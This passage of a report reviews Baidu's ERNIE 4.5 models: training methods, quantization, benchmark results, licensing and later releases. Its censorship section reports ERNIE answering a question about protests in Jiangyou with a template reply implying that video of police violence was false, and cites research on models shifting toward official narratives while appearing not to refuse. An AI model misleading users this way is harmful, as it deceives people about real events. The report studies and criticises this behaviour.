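where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes *a* more likely relative to *b* than it was at the start. DPO needs no separate scorer and no fresh attempts by the model, so it is simpler than reinforcement learning. Baidu describes UPO only as a modified form of reinforcement learning. The name suggests that it combines preference pairs with a score for the model's own attempts.

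Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-PT* describes fine-tuning the vision-language models on image understanding, specific tasks and chains of thought about pictures. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed. Developers can turn these models' thinking mode on or off for each request. Turning it on makes them work as reasoning models, which might help them add up the items on a photographed receipt, but it uses more tokens. Baidu mentions no such mode for the open text models, so a developer who wanted X1's kind of step-by-step reasoning in an open ERNIE had to use a vision-language model.

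### Training efficiency

Baidu reported a model FLOPs utilization of up to 47%, according to TechNode. This is the share of the chips' maximum computing speed used for the model's own calculations. The rest is lost mostly while chips wait for data or for each other. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or 282 billion operations per token for a model with 47 billion active parameters. A chip with a maximum of 1,000 trillion operations per second, running at 47% utilization, would process about 1,670 tokens per second. A thousand such chips would need about a week to process a trillion tokens, or nearly eleven days at 30% utilization.

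High utilization is difficult with MoE models because the experts are spread over many GPUs and tokens have to be sent to them. Baidu kept each layer's experts within one machine, where connections are fastest, and did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Chips have a higher maximum speed at 8 bits than at 16, so the utilization percentage depends on which maximum Baidu used.

FlashMask, an attention method that Baidu's engineers developed for PaddlePaddle, saves memory on long texts. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence and keep them separate with a mask, which specifies which tokens may draw on which. A full mask has an entry for every pair of tokens, or 17 billion for a sequence of 131,072 tokens. The forbidden entries usually lie in continuous blocks, so FlashMask records only where the blocks begin and end, with at most four numbers for each token,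 or about 524,000 in all. It can also skip the calculation for any block that the mask rules out completely.

### Memory and the claim of "lossless" compression

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. The 300B model's parameters take up 600 GB at 16 bits, 300 GB at 8, 150 GB at 4 and 75 GB at 2. vLLM recommends sixteen 80 GB GPUs for the 16-bit version and eight for the 8-bit version. Eight GPUs have 640 GB, so they could hold the 16-bit parameters but would have only 40 GB left for everything else.

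The GPU memory left after loading the weights must hold the attention results stored for every token in the conversation. The model has 64 attention heads but stores results for only 8, which cuts this memory to an eighth. Even so, if each head uses 128 numbers, as in the vision-language models, a full context of 131,072 tokens takes about 29 GB at 16 bits. The 2-bit model would fit on one 80 GB GPU and leave 5 GB free, enough for about 22,000 tokens at most.

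Baidu says its "convolutional code quantization" (CCQ) achieves "4-bit/2-bit lossless quantization". Ordinary 2-bit storage allows each parameter only four values, while 16-bit storage allows 65,536. A convolutional code, a technique long used in radio communication, makes the stored bits of neighbouring numbers overlap, so each decoded value depends on more than its own two bits and can take more than four values. This reduces the error but can't remove it, because a 75 GB file is too small to reproduce 600 GB of trained parameters exactly.

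"Lossless" can therefore mean only that the compressed model does about as well on tests. This is plausible at 4 bits but much harder to achieve at 2 bits. The 300B model's card gives no before-and-after scores for either version, so buyers have good reason to test the 2-bit one on their own work before relying on it.

### The costs of the split, and ERNIE 5.0

The separate experts made the vision-language models harder to run. According to vLLM, they prevent it from using torch.compile, which combines a model's operations into faster programs, or CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with less delay. The text models also had the advantage of speculative decoding in vLLM, in which a small add-on predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks them together.

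Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library was also late to support the models. It added the 0.3B model three weeks after the release and the vision-language models on 19 December 2025, nearly six months after the release. Until then, developers using the library had to run Baidu's own code with it, which a cautious company may not allow.

In other multimodal models, one router chooses from a single set of experts. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) examined three such models and found that their routers sent images and text to noticeably different experts in every layer, so some separation evidently develops without a rule. But only 11.8%, 8.7% and 3.2% of the experts were vision-exclusive, meaning that they favoured images over text ten to one. That is much less separation than in ERNIE 4.5, which reserves half its routed experts for vision, though these experts are smaller.

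Baidu dropped this split in its next generation. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes "modality-agnostic expert routing", in which the choice of expert no longer depends on the type of token. ERNIE 5.0 can generate text, images, video and audio, and it learns all four together from the start, whereas ERNIE 4.5 learned text first. With fixed sets of experts, Baidu would have had to decide in advance how many to assign to each type of data.

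Baidu changed the routing, the order of training and the training task at the same time, so this isn't a clean test of the two designs. The split made most sense for adding vision to a text model that already worked, but ERNIE 5.0 had no earlier text stage to protect.

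## What tests, use and Baidu's later releases show

Baidu released its 2025 models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It chose the benchmarks and the rival models for comparison, so its claims are worth checking against scores from outside testers.

### Baidu's own comparisons

In March, Baidu compared ERNIE 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and X1 with DeepSeek's R1. Shen reported in *Baidu launches new AI models, touts superiority to DeepSeek, OpenAI on benchmarks* that Baidu presented its new models as stronger than DeepSeek's and OpenAI's on certain benchmarks. That is a modest claim, because a developer that runs enough tests will usually come out ahead on some of them.

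These comparisons left out the strongest closed model of that spring, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, places it about 13 points above the best open model of the time on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. That open model, V3 0324, was an update to V3 that DeepSeek released eight days after ERNIE 4.5, so Baidu's comparison with DeepSeek was soon out of date.

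In June Baidu said that its 300B base model beat V3's base model on 22 of 28 tests. This is a good result for a model less than half V3's size, and the comparison is fair because both are base models. But base-model tests measure only the results of pre-training. Most customers use the post-trained versions, and a company can lose an early lead during post-training.

Baidu also compared its large vision-language model with OpenAI's o1, which was by then an old model. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) ranks OpenAI's newer o3 first among American models and DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 first among Chinese ones. Omitting o3 from the comparison was more serious than omitting R1, which cannot read images. The same report credits DeepSeek and Alibaba with most of the progress in China's frontier models.

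### Independent scores

The post-trained 300B model did poorly in Artificial Analysis' tests. It scored 15 on the Intelligence Index and ranked 339th of 523 models as of March 2026, according to Dataconomy's *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B*, which reproduces the results. The median for open models of similar size that do not reason step by step was 22. DeepSeek's V3 0324 also scored 22, although it was three months older than the open ERNIE. Any advantage Baidu had over DeepSeek after pre-training did not carry over to these tests of the finished models.

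The choice of tests matters here too. In mid-2025 the index consisted of seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. By 2026 Artificial Analysis was also testing models on long documents and on computer terminal tasks, which the open ERNIE handled very badly. The table compares the open ERNIE with a preview of ERNIE 5.0, the closed reasoning model that Baidu introduced in November 2025. The figures for the preview come from Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*.

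| Test | What it covers | ERNIE 4.5 300B (open) | ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | combined score | 15 | 29 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge in many subjects | 77.6% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 81.1% | 77.7% |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 41.3% | 85.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 46.7% | 81.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | 3.5% | 12.7% |
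| TerminalBench Hard | work in a computer terminal | 6.1% | 25.0% |
| LCR | reasoning over long documents | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The open model did well on questions like those in school or university exams, and it scored 93.1% on MATH-500, not far below R1. But it almost completely failed the long-document test, so it may be unable to reason about a long contract even though its context window is long enough to hold one.

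Design for Online's *Baidu* also lists a GPQA score of 81.1% for the open model. This looks wrong because it is higher than ERNIE 5.0's score, though the open model is older and was far behind on every other test in the table. The score is weak evidence of scientific ability, since the model may have seen some of the questions in training, or the test or the record may contain an error. Li had warned in 2024 that developers train towards the tests.

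The open model was at least cheap to use. It generated 2.3 million tokens on the index tests, while the median for its class was 8.1 million. That output would cost about $2.50 at $1.10 per million tokens, the median price among companies offering the model. A model with the median output and median price for the class would cost about $19. The open model was slow, though, generating 29 tokens per second against a median of 54.5.

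ERNIE 5.0 improved greatly on the open model, partly because it reasons before answering, but it was still well behind other companies' open models. In April 2026 the best open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54 on the index, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 52. The leading closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60. The ERNIE 5.0 preview was about five months old by then, which explains some of the gap, but anyone could download a model that scored nearly twice as high as Baidu's closed one. This weakens Li's 2024 view that the best models would be closed, at least as a reason for Baidu to close its own.

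### Safety and political censorship

Baidu's model card for the 300B model contains installation instructions, sample prompts and the licence, but no safety tests. Companies that download ERNIE 4.5 must do their own safety training, and they cannot tell from the card how much of this work remains. Li had warned in 2024 that open models would require such training.

Outside groups have mostly tested the chatbot. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, includes tests of ERNIE Bot, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu AI's GLM and a DeepSeek vision model on politically sensitive pictures, such as photographs of the Tiananmen Square and Hong Kong protests. The Chinese models showed stronger censorship in response to such images. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested Ernie and four other Chinese chatbots with false claims promoted by Beijing and found that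 the group failed 60% of the time. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) questioned Ernie, DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese, from accounts set to New York. The full title of its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, describes propaganda and censorship as "baked into" Chinese chatbots.

Censorship in a chatbot is not necessarily in the model's weights. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked several models on their makers' websites about police in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan where there had been protests. GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2 declined to answer. DeepSeek's R1 began to describe the protests, and then the whole answer disappeared from the screen. ERNIE 4.5 gave a template reply implying that video evidence of police beating protesters was false.

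A filter outside the model must have removed R1's answer, since the model had already written it. Baidu's chat service also uses such filters, which can block a question, a search result or a finished answer. The downloadable version of ERNIE 4.5 comes without these filters. It may answer more freely than the chatbot, or it may have learned the same official line in training, and tests of the website cannot show which.

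Researchers can study this directly when they have the weights. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined nine open-weight models from five developers, none of them an ERNIE model. In four of the models, Frank located a pattern of internal activity associated with political sensitivity and removed it. Three then accurately answered questions they had previously evaded. The fourth answered with the wrong historical events, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship.

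Frank also found that counting refusals can badly underestimate censorship. Across three generations of one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero while the answers moved towards the official narrative. ERNIE's reply about Jiangyou would pass a test that only counts refusals. In a broader screen of 46 models, Frank compared answers to questions about the Chinese Communist Party with answers to closely matched questions about Western countries. The differences in treatment were concentrated in a few Chinese models, and the leading Western models showed none. A company that plans to build on the open weights should test them with such questions and read the answers.

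### Downloads and revenue

In June 2026, a year after the release, the Hugging Face page for the 300B post-trained model showed 1,318 downloads in the previous month. That is a small number for the flagship text model of a company of Baidu's size. It understates use somewhat, because a company may download the model once and serve thousands of customers with it, and because the figure leaves out the PaddlePaddle version and copies on other sites. Few people have the sixteen GPUs that the model needs at full precision, so the smaller models are probably more popular.

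The small models may also matter more as parts of other products. Baidu built PaddleOCR-VL, a compact model that reads documents, on ERNIE 4.5. A business that scans invoices may well want a small model that turns pages into text on its own machines, and it has little use for a general-purpose one with 300 billion parameters.

It is harder to say whether any of this earned Baidu money. The argument that it did is that free models bring customers to Baidu's cloud business. A developer tries an ERNIE model for free and builds a product around it. When the product attracts users, the developer needs far more computing power and may rent it from Baidu, whose engineers know best how to run the model. Open weights can also reassure cautious customers, who could take the model elsewhere if Baidu raised its prices. Alibaba was already using its open models this way.

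The developer can rent the computing power from anyone, which weakens this argument. Several companies sell access to the 300B model, and under the licence they owe Baidu nothing. Baidu itself did the same with DeepSeek's R1, which it sold on Qianfan. Opening a model helps its maker's cloud only if that cloud gains more users than it loses to cheaper ones.

Growth in Baidu's total cloud revenue cannot show the effect of releasing the ERNIE 4.5 weights. The cloud business was already growing fast in 2024, before the release, and demand for computing power was rising across the industry. Qianfan also sells other companies' models, so the total includes revenue from customers who came for DeepSeek rather than ERNIE. To measure the effect of the release, Baidu would have to report how many customers first used a downloaded ERNIE model and how much they later spent, preferably with similar figures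 for customers who had never downloaded one.

### What Baidu opened and what it kept closed

Baidu continued to release both open and closed models after June 2025.

| Released | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | ERNIE X1.1, reasoning | closed |
| September 2025 | ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking, text reasoning | open |
| November 2025 | ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, reasoning about text and images | open |
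| November 2025 | ERNIE 5.0, text, images, audio and video | closed |
| Spring 2026 | ERNIE 5.1 | closed |
| 5 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | open, Baidu's own licence |
| 24 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | open, Apache 2.0 |

For the first year, Baidu opened its small models and kept the large ones closed. The June release had lacked an open text model with step-by-step reasoning. The 21B Thinking model provided one, but customers still had to pay Baidu for access to X1.1. The contrast sharpened in November 2025, when Baidu introduced two models that *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* describes as a lightweight open one and a giant proprietary one. The open model extended the 21B Thinking model, and the proprietary one was ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu (2025) announced as its latest foundation model.

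Baidu published a long technical report on how ERNIE 5.0 works in February 2026. Wang and colleagues put the model at the trillion-parameter scale, with less than 3% of the parameters active for each token. They trained it so that smaller models could be extracted from it, and one of these kept nearly all of the performance with 35.8% of the total parameters. Baidu could therefore have released a smaller ERNIE 5.0 without training one from scratch, but it released no ERNIE 5.0 weights of any size.

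Baidu also kept ERNIE 5.1 closed. The Decoder objected that without the weights nobody could verify Baidu's benchmark scores or its claims about efficiency. It is right about efficiency, because outsiders cannot tell from the model's answers whether Baidu cut pre-training costs by 94%, as it said. But outsiders can check the scores, since they can test a closed model through its app or API, as Artificial Analysis did with the ERNIE 5.0 preview.

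Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model with 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active per token, which Baidu trained from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens. It needs less than a third as much computation per token as the 300B ERNIE 4.5 and accepts about a million tokens, eight times as many. To make such long inputs practical, Baidu gave only one layer in seven access to every earlier token. The other layers compress each block of 128 tokens into a single entry, so each stores about 8,200 entries for a million tokens, plus a short stretch of recent text.

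Baidu broke with Li's view of open-source AI, which he had called a "wealth trap", in June 2025. *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) treats the later release as the decisive break, though it partly acknowledges the earlier one. The 2026 release was new in that Baidu opened a new generation at launch, before selling a closed version.

The same article misleadingly says that Baidu used an open-source licence. According to TrustList's directory entry *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base*, the base model comes under Baidu's own "ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement". The entry advises companies to read the terms before using the model commercially. Baidu's licensing became less open, since in 2025 it had released even its base models under Apache 2.0.

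The post-trained version has the more generous terms. Baidu began selling ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview through Qianfan on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). It released the weights under Apache 2.0 thirteen days later, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) and ifanr's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). With ERNIE 4.5, Baidu had released the weights three and a half months after the paid product.

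Baidu's scores for the Preview make it competitive with other recent open models, but not clearly the best. Local Model Watch's *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026) reproduces results from thirteen of the twenty tests on the model card, including scores for four Chinese rivals. ERNIE came first on four of the thirteen, including a test of terminal work (46.5, ahead of 44.4 for the next model, Hy4) and one on questions about office documents. It beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on nine. It was weaker at some longer professional tasks, scoring 64.2 on APEX-Agents, compared with 77.6 for Hy4 and 69.8 for V4.1 Flash. Unlike in 2025, Baidu compared its model with current rivals, and it published several tests that it lost.

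Until November 2026, Baidu mainly released the weights of its smaller models and kept its best ones for paying customers. The ten models of June 2025 were a partial exception, since four of them were large, but X1 was not among them. ERNIE 5.5 Flash is a more important exception because it is probably better than ERNIE 5.0, although it is much smaller and its name suggests that Baidu regards it as the light version of its generation. Baidu reports that it scored 46.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, while Artificial Analysis measured 12.7% for the ERNIE 5.0 preview. Differences in how the two ran the test are unlikely to explain the whole gap. It is less certain whether ERNIE 5.5 Flash also beats ERNIE 5.1, and finding out would require testing both under the same conditions.
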